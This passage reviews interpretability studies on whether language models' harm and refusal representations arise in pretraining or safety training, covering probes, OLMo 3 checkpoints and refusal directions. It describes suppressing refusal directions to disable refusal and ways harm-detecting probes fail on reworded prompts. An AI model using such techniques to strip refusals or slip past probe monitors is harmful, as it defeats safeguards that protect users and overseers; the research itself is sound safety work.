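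### Encoders with no safety training

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) studies some models that are not chatbots, including BERT, a 2018 encoder that produces representations of text and has never learned to answer or refuse anything. Ermellino and colleagues trained linear probes on 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts from each of several domains. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the probe flags.

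BERT's F1 was about 0.95 on prompts about finance and about 0.91 on law, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.99 and 0.98. Scores were much lower on ToxiGen, a collection of hate speech that mostly avoids explicit slurs and threats. BERT scored about 0.69 there, and no model scored above 0.75. If half the prompts were unsafe, labelling all of them unsafe would score 0.67, so these probes had learned little about implied hostility.

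BERT's results show that a probe can separate safe from unsafe prompts in some domains even when the model has had no safety training. They are weaker evidence that BERT has a concept of harm, since topic and vocabulary might be enough to separate prompts about finance. The study also has no matched base and chat models, so it can't measure what chat training adds.

Ermellino and colleagues say their probe's direction plays a causal part in the model's decisions, but their experiment doesn't test this. They subtracted the direction from the hidden states of unsafe prompts and fed the results back to the same probe, which then labelled them safe. Any linear probe would do the same, because subtracting α times the unit-length direction w/‖w‖ lowers the score w·h + b by α‖w‖, and the score must fall below zero once α is large enough. The language model never processed the altered hidden states,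 so its behaviour could not have changed.

### Setting this against the Alpaca result

Xu and colleagues concluded from Alpaca's low probe accuracy that only safety-aligned models distinguish harmful requests. The base models tested by Zhou, Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos are counterexamples. The most important is Llama 2, because Llama-2-chat is one of the models that outscored Alpaca. If Llama 2 separates harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy before any safety training, safety training isn't needed to explain why Llama-2-chat does too.

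Alpaca's low score is less convincing evidence than these high ones, because a weaker base model or an unfamiliar template could have caused it. Google's scanner may also have missed the distinction in a base model. Its score for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.69, but Tsatsos measured 0.908 on the same model. The scanner uses only the final token, while Tsatsos averaged eight tokens and trained the probe's weights. A base model has not been trained to prepare an answer at the end of a request, so it may not collect information about harm there. If so, chat training could raise σ sharply by moving that information to the final token or strengthening it there, without supplying the distinction itself.

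It is still uncertain why Alpaca scored badly. Finding out would require testing Llama 1 7B, Alpaca and an early 7B Vicuna with the same prompts and probes, with the prompts in a format each model can handle. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues ran that comparison.

### Where refusal comes from

A matched comparison of probes can show that a base model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but not how the chat model came to refuse them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models already refuse some requests. This doesn't fit the simplest account, in which pretraining supplies the distinction and safety training supplies the refusal. They tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B, and counted answers that opened with stock phrases of refusal. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of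 harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for their chat versions.

Llama 1 7B, the model Stanford turned into Alpaca, refused about half of the harmful requests. The three models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, so Llama 1 7B can't have refused much more than 10% of them. Its answers therefore depended on the kind of request, and its hidden states must have carried information about that difference. Unless Stanford's fine-tuning erased this information, Alpaca probably had it too, and the probe failed to detect it.

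It is less clear where base models learned to refuse. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include its refusals. In a comment on the post, the researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out that developers had used Qwen 1.5 models to generate pretraining data for Qwen2, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports substantial refusal rates in Qwen's pretrained models and suggests that their pretraining data contained examples of aligned behaviour. Comparing base and chat models in such families may therefore mean comparing models that have had a little safety training with models that have had a lot.

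This objection mostly doesn't apply to Llama 1 and Llama 2, because almost all of their pretraining text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Llama 2 results are therefore the clearest support for the view that pretraining supplies the distinction. Even Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is publicly documented, refused 13% of harmful requests in a follow-up test reported in the comments.

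Chat training seems to have changed refusal more in some families than in others. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's refusal direction could also raise or nearly eliminate refusals in the base model, so chat training had probably strengthened an existing mechanism. By contrast, Llama 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna v1.1, gave long moral explanations. Suppressing the refusal direction worked on Vicuna only when the direction came from Vicuna itself, and it did not work on Llama 1. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so it may have acquired a new way of refusing along with the new style.

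Two other studies appear to disagree about whether the refusal direction itself comes from pretraining. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that the hidden states of four base models lined up with their chat versions' refusal directions on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. They suggest that safety training repurposes an existing representation. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted refusal directions separately from base and chat models and found that they differed. Steering a base model with the chat model's direction worked, but steering a chat model with the base model's direction had limited effect. A truthfulness direction, by contrast, was similar in both models and worked when moved from base to chat.

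The two findings are compatible because a base model can contain the information that a chat model later uses to refuse and still lack part of the mechanism that turns that information into a refusal. Arditi and colleagues' comparison measures what the base model's hidden states contain, and any direction that correlates with harm would pass it. Du and colleagues used a stricter test, measuring what changes a chat model's behaviour.

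## The case that probes read wording, not harm

The two views so far disagree about when a model comes to represent harm, but both treat a successful probe as evidence that it does. In most of these experiments, the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, which differ in vocabulary, sentence form and punctuation. A probe that picks up any of these differences will score well, whether or not the model has a concept of harm. Equal scores for a base model and a chat model would do little to settle when that concept arises, because both models encode the wording of their prompts.

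### Probes on unseen data

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this objection in *False Sense of Security*. They used support vector machines as probes on the last token's final-layer hidden state in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections, as in earlier studies.

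They then tested the probes on three datasets that were not in the training data. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful ones. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench is therefore the share of harmful requests that the probe identifies. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval.

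| Chat model | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6 | 84.6 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 21.7 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 41.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 85.6 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2 | 81.4 | 12.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6 | 84.0 | 43.4 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6 | 87.6 | 36.2 | 21.0 |

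These probes caught fewer than half of the harmful requests, which is worse than a coin flip, apparently because they classified most prompts unlike their harmful training set as harmless. Using larger models did not help, and the probe on the 70B Llama did worse than the one on the 8B. Results were even worse when the harmful training set was ForbiddenQuestions instead, with the probe on Gemma 3 27B catching none of the HarmBench requests.

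Safety training made no clear difference to how many requests the probes caught. Wang and colleagues ran the AdvBench test on three base models as well as their chat versions. The probes caught 33% of the requests in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 34% in the chat version, 47% and 42% in Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% and 43% in Qwen2.5 14B. The base model did better in two of the three families, although the paper describes the chat models as marginally better.

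Probes on the first layer also reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. A model has done very little processing by that layer, so most of that accuracy probably comes from individual words and short phrases. Probes on later layers transferred somewhat better. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of AdvBench requests caught rose from 23% at the first layer to 32% at the middle one and 42% at the last. Catching 42% is still a failure, but probes on the middle and last layers did better than those on the first in all three models tested, which suggests that the later layers add something useful beyond the words.

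### Word counts, cleaned prompts and paraphrases

To find out how far wording alone could go, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which have no access to a language model. Such a classifier counts how often each word w occurs in a prompt, n(w), and computes

score = log[P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ n(w) · log[P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)].

These classifiers compute a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, but over word counts instead of hidden states. A word that is ten times as common in the harmful training prompts as in the harmless ones adds log 10 to the sum each time it appears. The classifiers, some of which counted pairs or triples of words, scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, and usually above 95%. A test on familiar data therefore can't distinguish a probe that responds to words from one that responds to harm, although this doesn't prove that the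 probes rely on words.

The next experiment separated wording from harm. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful prompts, replacing the dangerous content but keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their form but not their meaning. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes classified correctly, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

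| Chat model | Harmful training set | Original (harmful) | Cleaned (harmless) | Cleaned and paraphrased (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

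The probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmful but only 4% after they were paraphrased, although neither version asked for anything dangerous. This is the best evidence that these probes respond to wording.

However, the experiment covers harmful prompts only in their original form, while it covers harmless prompts in both forms. If the probes had also caught paraphrased harmful requests, they would have been using content as well as form. Some cleaned prompts may also read strangely, because GPT-4o was told to use innocent words that looked or sounded like the originals, as in "launder money" → "lauder clothes".

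Finally, Wang and colleagues ran their probes on the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as questions about killing Python processes. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful, so they were evidently responding to alarming words as well as sentence form.

### Punctuation and untrained models

Final punctuation alone can be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The punctuation that Llorente-Saguer stripped from his prompts appeared on every AdvBench request but on only 0.1% of the Alpaca instructions, and a rule based only on that difference had an AUROC above 0.99. A probe on the last token of a bare prompt reads the full stop directly. A study that leaves the punctuation in could therefore report near-perfect separation even if the model had no information about harm.

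Punctuation is unlikely to explain Wang and colleagues' results, though. None of the HarmBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's data ended in punctuation, and cleaning had nearly the same effect on HarmBench as on AdvBench.

If a probe detects something the model has learned, it should fail on a model that has learned nothing. In 2026, researchers tested this on OLMo 3 7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout training. For 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model, they computed a difference of means between harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a large dataset sorted by type of harm, and harmless prompts from Alpaca. On held-out prompts from the same sources, AUROC was already close to its maximum of 1 in the untrained model.

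Some simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose an untrained model gives each word w a random vector e(w) of length 1, and the hidden state is roughly the average of the vectors for the words so far:

h ≈ Σ f(w) · e(w),

where f(w) is the share of the prompt that consists of word w. Let a(w) and b(w) be the average shares in the harmful and harmless prompts. The difference of means is then

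v ≈ Σ [a(w) − b(w)] · e(w).

Random vectors with thousands of entries lie almost at right angles to each other, so the products of different words' vectors nearly vanish, and

v·h ≈ Σ f(w) · [a(w) − b(w)].

A word-count classifier raises a prompt's score for each word that is more common in the harmful prompts and lowers it for each word that is more common in the harmless ones. A real network is more complicated, but it can pass on the identity of its input words without any training.

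The researchers then removed cues from the test prompts one at a time. They had a language model rewrite the prompts in different vocabulary, which lowered AUROC at early checkpoints to between about 0.6 and 0.8 for some types of harm. AUROC stayed near its maximum for prompts about violence and privacy, so some other cue must have remained. The untrained model's AUROC fell close to 0.5 only when the researchers compared the harmful originals with Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts, which have the same structure. When they used the paraphrased versions instead, so that harmful and harmless prompts again differed in form, AUROC returned to high values early in training.

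A control with random labels doesn't catch this problem. Shuffling the training labels for the OLMo probes gave an average AUROC of 0.51, about chance, but the correctly labelled probes scored near the maximum on a model that had learned nothing.

### Bad cutoffs and bad rankings

Defenders of probes can reply that low accuracy on new data may come from a misplaced cutoff. Suppose prompts in a new style have hidden states that differ from the old ones by a constant vector d. The probe's score becomes

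w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d,

so every score moves by the same amount, w·d. The order of the prompts stays the same, but all of them may end up on one side of the cutoff. The table shows an invented probe with its cutoff at 0.

| Test prompts | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 4, 5, 6 | −6, −5, −4 | 100% | 1.0 |
| New style, all scores 7 lower | −3, −2, −1 | −13, −12, −11 | 0% | 1.0 |
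| Harmful scores 7 lower, harmless scores 3 higher | −3, −2, −1 | −3, −2, −1 | 0% | 0.5 |

In the second row, the probe scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one but still classifies all the harmful prompts as harmless. Lowering the cutoff to −7 would restore perfect accuracy. In the third row, the two groups come from datasets with different styles and their scores shift by different amounts, so no cutoff will help. Accuracy on harmful prompts is 0% in both rows, so that figure alone doesn't show whether moving the cutoff would fix the problem.

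A bad cutoff does not fully explain Wang and colleagues' results. Their probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 14.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and only 13.0% of the harmful HarmBench ones. Every flagged Dolly prompt therefore scored higher than every missed HarmBench prompt, so at least 0.144 × 0.870, or 12.5%, of the harmless–harmful pairs are in the wrong order. This limits the AUROC to at most about 0.87, and the same two percentages are compatible with a value as low as 0.11.

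Other studies directly report how well probes rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and this ranking declines less than accuracy does on new datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on a mixture of datasets covering harmful requests, adversarial prompts and attempts to hijack AI agents. He left out each of 17 datasets in turn and tested on the missing one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the pooled left-out datasets. At the default cutoff, the same method caught 42.8% of the HarmBench requests. Reading the last token of the chat template instead of the last token of the request raised that to 65%.

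Training a probe on a broader mixture of datasets seems to help it generalise. On AdvBench, which was in neither probe's training data, Fomin's probe flagged 90.8% of the requests in Llama 3.1 8B, while the one that Wang and colleagues trained on only two datasets flagged 41.7%. With many datasets in the mixture, no single quirk of phrasing separates harmful from harmless prompts throughout. Even so, a second classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, using the hidden states. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to label the prompt correctly.

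How well a probe transfers to new data also depends on the type of probe. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) left out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn, using nine chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best single-layer linear probe fell from an AUROC of 0.941 on familiar data to 0.842 on the omitted benchmarks. A classifier that combined the difference-of-means scores from every layer started lower, at 0.911, but fell only to 0.889. Sim and Park also measured separation, the gap between the two groups' scores relative to their spread. Linear probes kept 43% of their separation on a new benchmark, while the difference of means kept all of it on average. A linear probe adjusts its weights to exploit whatever separates the training prompts, including accidents of phrasing, so part of the drop comes from the classifier rather than the model.

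A probe that is good at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones still needs a cutoff to classify them, and a cutoff chosen on one dataset may not work on another. Tsatsos set the cutoffs for his base-model probes to catch 90% of the harmful questions in XSTest, but the same cutoffs caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a second benchmark. The false-alarm rate on harmless prompts may also change between datasets, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns about detectors in deployed systems.

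### What the model can do that the probe cannot

A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the model lacks a concept of harm. Wang and colleagues' training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so wording was enough to tell the two apart, and the probes learned to rely on it. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to draw on this ability.

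That conclusion is reasonable, but these answers don't show what a model represents when it isn't asked about safety. The question itself may prompt the model to compute something it would not compute while reading an ordinary request. The questions also covered only AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, where alarming words are a good guide to harm. The test included only chat models, so it doesn't show what pretraining supplied.

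XSTest provides better evidence because its harmful and harmless questions share alarming words, which makes them harder to tell apart by wording. Tsatsos used these questions to compare his base-model probes with classifiers that saw only the text. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat it on every held-out group of questions in all four models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that requires no fitting. In seven of eight models, the method separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with alarming wording at an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.95, within the first fifth of the layers.

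The advantage of Tsatsos's probes over the text-only classifier was much smaller on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts were produced by a different method. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 there, and the classifier scored 0.64. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.03, and the intervals overlapped. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes seem to detect a mixture of harm and the appearance of harm.

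The chat models themselves also respond to both wording and harm. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took prompts that eight chat models had previously answered and added one alarming word, unrelated to the request, to the end. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. A probe that detects alarming words may therefore be detecting something that affects refusal, even though it isn't a concept of harm.

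The OLMo checkpoints also give some support to the view that models learn more than wording. On the cleaned prompts, the untrained model was near chance, and AUROC rose fairly steadily over training. Much of that rise came during pretraining, before any safety training. Word identity was available from the start, so it can't explain the improvement.

### Controls for a convincing study

These failures suggest five controls for anyone who wants to claim that a probe has found a representation of harm:

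1. A classifier that sees only the text, trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe.
2. Harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary, sentence form, length and punctuation.
3. A test on datasets that played no part in training, with harmful and harmless prompts from the same source where possible.
4. Both the AUROC and the detection rate at a cutoff fixed in advance, since either can look good while the other is poor.
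5. The same probe on an untrained copy of the model, where it should score about 0.5.

A study of what safety training adds also needs to apply all of this to a base model and its chat version.

Of the results described so far, Tsatsos's come closest. He included a text-only comparison, harmful and harmless prompts that share alarming words, a second benchmark, fixed cutoffs, and matched base and chat models, but no untrained model. Llorente-Saguer removed punctuation, tested on unseen datasets and reported detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. But he compared his probe with random directions and with how predictable each prompt was to the model, not with word counts. He also took his harmful prompts from one source and his alarming but harmless ones from another, so differences between the sources could have helped his probe. The OLMo test includes an untrained model and matched prompts.

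The studies that started the debate meet fewer of these conditions. Zheng and colleagues used paired "how to" questions with nearly equal average lengths, 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so the separation they found is hard to attribute to sentence form or length, though they tested only chat models. Zhou and colleagues compared base and chat models but tested on prompts from the same sources as the training set.

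This weakens the case that pretraining supplies the representation but doesn't overturn it. Near-perfect probe accuracy in Llama 2 is now weak evidence, because a word-count classifier might have matched it. In the better-controlled results, probes on base models still separate harmful from harmless requests better than the text-only classifiers do. But those results come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose pretraining text may include refusals from earlier chatbots. Llama 2 largely avoids that problem but has not yet been tested with the same controls.

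## What safety training changes inside the model

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version shows only the start and end of the process. Researchers need checkpoints from throughout one model's training to find out when a representation of harm appears and how later training affects it. Much of the evidence from such checkpoints comes from one model, OLMo 3 7B.

OLMo 3's chat training begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. DPO uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each stage teaches things other than safety, so a change inside the model at any stage is only suggestive evidence of what safety training does.

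Safety training could create a harm direction, reuse one from pretraining, or rotate it. Rotation is the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose fine-tuning rotated the whole space, so that every hidden state h became Rh. The harm direction v is a difference between two averages, so it would become Rv. Rotations preserve dot products, which gives

(Rv)·(Rh) = v·h.

If safety training applied the same rotation R to all of the model's activations and to its harm direction v, every request would keep its old score, even if the angle between v and Rv were large. A rotated harm direction is therefore evidence that the model learned something new about harm only if it moved differently from the model's other representations.

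### Harm directions across OLMo 3's training

Maruyama and Pace ran the OLMo 3 study that found near-perfect probe scores in an untrained model. They studied 39 checkpoints, 36 from before chat training and three from during or after it. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference-of-means direction for each of seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence. Each category had 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca. An eighth direction, for general harm, drew equally on all seven categories.

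Every direction came from layer 15, where the general direction had its highest AUROC in the finished chat model. That choice may favour the chat checkpoints, because harm could be easiest to read at a different layer in the base model.

Maruyama and Pace measured the relations between categories by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each category's cosine with general harm changed sharply in the first 1,000 training steps, then stayed fairly flat for the rest of pretraining. The lengths of the directions also settled early, while the harmful and harmless groups both became much less scattered. Less scattered groups are easier to separate even if their averages don't move, so probe scores can rise during pretraining without the model learning anything specific to harm.

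The general harm direction kept changing during training. Maruyama and Pace compared it across checkpoints and found three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and chat training. Directions were similar within a block and less similar between blocks. The largest shift came between the base model and the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, and it mostly persisted through DPO and into the final model. Maruyama and Pace don't know how many training steps separate those two checkpoints, and the shift may look abrupt partly because they had no checkpoints in between to examine.

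This shift looks more like a general rotation than new learning about harm. The averages for all seven categories changed at the same points in training, and the average for the harmless prompts tended to change then too. Tsatsos similarly found that in DeepSeek's fine-tuned models, directions for unrelated properties turned about as much as the direction for harm.

Harm directions from about step 80,000 onwards also separated harmful from harmless prompts at later checkpoints, including the chat ones. The chat model's harm directions likewise separated the prompts at pretraining checkpoints back to roughly the same step. Something close to the final harm direction was therefore usable long before safety training. However, the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the stable representation may partly have been of their wording.

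Steering is a stricter test because it measures behaviour. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model's hidden states and had another language model judge the answers. Half the test prompts were harmful. The unmodified model refused about 31% of all prompts, so it refused at most about 62% of the harmful ones.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the model incoherent, and rescaling them did not give reliable control. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly. Those from the chat checkpoints had a much stronger effect, and adding even a small amount greatly increased refusal.

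The modest effect of the pretraining directions suggests that the chat model's refusals respond to something it had already learned in pretraining. The stronger effect of the chat directions has two possible explanations, and Maruyama and Pace's experiment can't distinguish between them. They suggest that safety training made the model more sensitive to harm. But in a model that refuses harmful requests, the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts may also reflect the coming refusal, in which case adding that difference would raise the refusal rate directly.

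### Moral content and refusal in the same model

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked two other representations in OLMo 3 7B, of moral content and of refusal. The moral representation comes from three datasets of stories, fables and everyday statements. Each dataset gives one direction, the difference of means between morally loaded and neutral passages, and the three directions span what the paper calls a moral subspace. Moral content overlaps with harm but isn't the same thing. For example, a fable about a greedy dog has moral content but doesn't ask for anything dangerous.

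The moral subspace had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its final pretraining form at step 1,000, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 41 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757. The cosine was still 0.757 after DPO and stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 throughout reinforcement learning. Maruyama and Pace's harm directions also shifted most during supervised fine-tuning.

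A linear probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, which shows that the rotation did not make moral content harder to read. Because accuracy had already reached 100% by step 1,000, the probe could not detect any later improvement.

The refusal direction changed much more. Reblitz-Richardson computed it in the chat model by contrasting requests the model refuses with requests it answers, at the template token just before the answer. The same contrast in the base model gives a possible precursor. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees.

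To judge whether 0.155 is small, we need to know what unrelated directions would score. OLMo 3's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and two completely random directions in a space that size have an average cosine, ignoring its sign, of

√(2 / (π × 4096)) ≈ 0.012.

Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated directions look alike. Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 entries, one of which is always +30 or −30 while the rest are +1 or −1 at random. Two unrelated states would have a cosine of about 0.47 in absolute value, because the one large entry dominates both. If all the entries were +1 or −1, the typical value would be about 0.03. The large entry in this example accounts for about 47% of the variance. A single entry accounts for 59% in Qwen2.5 7B, but no entry accounts for more than 1.4% in OLMo 3.

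A matched null shows how large a cosine can arise by chance, using random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's hidden states. For the refusal comparison, 95% of these chance cosines were below 0.070. The measured cosine was 0.155, about twice that, so the base model contains a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

Noisy estimates could also produce a low cosine, so Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in half and compared the directions from each half. Reliability was 0.99 for both models, and correcting for the remaining noise raises the cosine only to 0.156. Over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the precursor settled into its final form without moving steadily closer to the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

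Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model inherits moral content from pretraining, whereas chat training largely builds the refusal direction. The paper contrasts 0.999 for moral content with 0.155 for refusal, which exaggerates the difference, because the first figure comes from comparing pretraining checkpoints with each other and the second from comparing a base model with a chat model. Between the base and chat models, the figure for moral content is 0.757, still far above 0.155.

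Token position may explain some of the remaining gap. The moral directions are averaged over the words of a passage, while the refusal direction comes from a template token that the base model never learned to use. On bare requests, the harm directions in Llorente-Saguer's small models rotated much less between the base and chat versions, except in Gemma 3.

### Carrying refusal from base to chat

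A direction can turn a long way and still work, so researchers should test the base model's direction in the chat model. In Du and colleagues' figures, this transfer works much better for truthfulness than for refusal.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a truthfulness probe trained on the base model classified the chat model's hidden states about as well as the chat model's own probe, with differences from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. The base model's truthfulness direction also flipped the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as the chat model's own direction did. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, their effects never differed by more than 0.04.

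For refusal, by contrast, Du and colleagues found very low cosine similarity between the base and chat models' directions, which they extracted using 128 AdvBench requests and 128 Alpaca instructions. They then tested directions from three models on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused when it is suppressed | Harmless requests refused when it is added |
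|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified chat model) | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect in either test, possibly because it was a poor direction to begin with. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and suppressing its own direction lowered that only to 17%. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective token position for each model separately, using the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the chat model. That difference may partly explain the low cosine.

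Token position cannot fully explain why the base model's direction transfers poorly to the chat model. In Gemma 2 9B, both directions came from the last token, yet suppressing the base model's direction lowered the chat model's refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while suppressing the chat model's own direction eliminated them.

In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, by contrast, the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% achieved with the chat model's own direction. The base direction must therefore overlap with the mechanism behind those refusals. Du and colleagues describe this transfer as unsuccessful too, and the base direction was weaker at inducing refusals of harmless requests (27%, against 68% for the chat direction). Qwen's pretraining text may already have contained refusals, which would have left less for chat training to add.

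The refusal direction in the third row of the table comes from the other fine-tune, a supervised model trained on the Tulu 3 dataset. That model shares only its base model with Meta's chat version, yet its refusal direction worked well in Meta's model. The two training runs may have arrived at similar directions because both attached refusal to the same information in the base model. They may also have used similar examples of refusal.

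### What the stages of chat training add

Supervised fine-tuning seems to establish the refusal direction, and later training strengthens its effect. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) estimated this direction at successive OLMo checkpoints using 60 AdvBench prompts. At the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, the direction already aligned closely with the final model's and affected refusal, but substantially less than at later checkpoints.

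The end of pretraining can also affect how preference training changes refusal, even in models that behave alike after supervised fine-tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning they refused harmful requests at similar rates, but after the same DPO recipe their rates diverged. The F statistic, which compares variation between versions with variation between repeated runs, rose from 3.3 to 16.4. The version labelled "safety" refused harmful requests most consistently.

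*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined parameters instead of hidden states. The researchers gave each parameter W a score for its part in producing a harmful response:

I = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(response | prompt).

Setting W to zero changes L by about −I, so a parameter with a strongly negative score helps to produce the response. The researchers zeroed the parameters with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8B model.

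They then measured harmful output under an attack that gets past refusal, along with accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. If a compact and separate set of parameters supports harmful output, zeroing that set should remove most of the harm while barely lowering the quiz score. With quiz accuracy down by at most 5 percentage points, harmfulness fell by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in the base version. In Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by 96% in the chat version and 94% in the base version. Qwen's base model was already refusing or adding warnings to 48% of harmful requests, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of safety training.

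Zeroing these parameters also made most of the chat models refuse more, which could explain much of the fall in harmful output, so the researchers repeated the test with refusal disabled. The table shows how much harmfulness fell at different stages of OLMo 3 7B's training, with the permitted loss of quiz accuracy in brackets.

| Checkpoint | Refusal active (5 points) | Refusal disabled (5 points) | Refusal disabled (10 points) |
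|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| End of pretraining | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 83% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, most of the reduction depended on refusal. From DPO onwards, most of it remained without refusal, so the parameters that produce harmful text had become easier to separate from those needed for the quiz. The 10-point figures look better than they should because the chat checkpoints answered only 43% to 45% of the quiz questions correctly to begin with. But the gap between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is also large at 5 points.

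Instruction tuning alone does not seem to be enough. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, reached only 40% with refusal disabled and a 10-point loss, compared with 97% for Llama 3.1 8B's chat version. The OLMo results suggest that preference training is the cause, although the DPO checkpoint had also received more training overall. The researchers say a controlled experiment is needed to settle the question.

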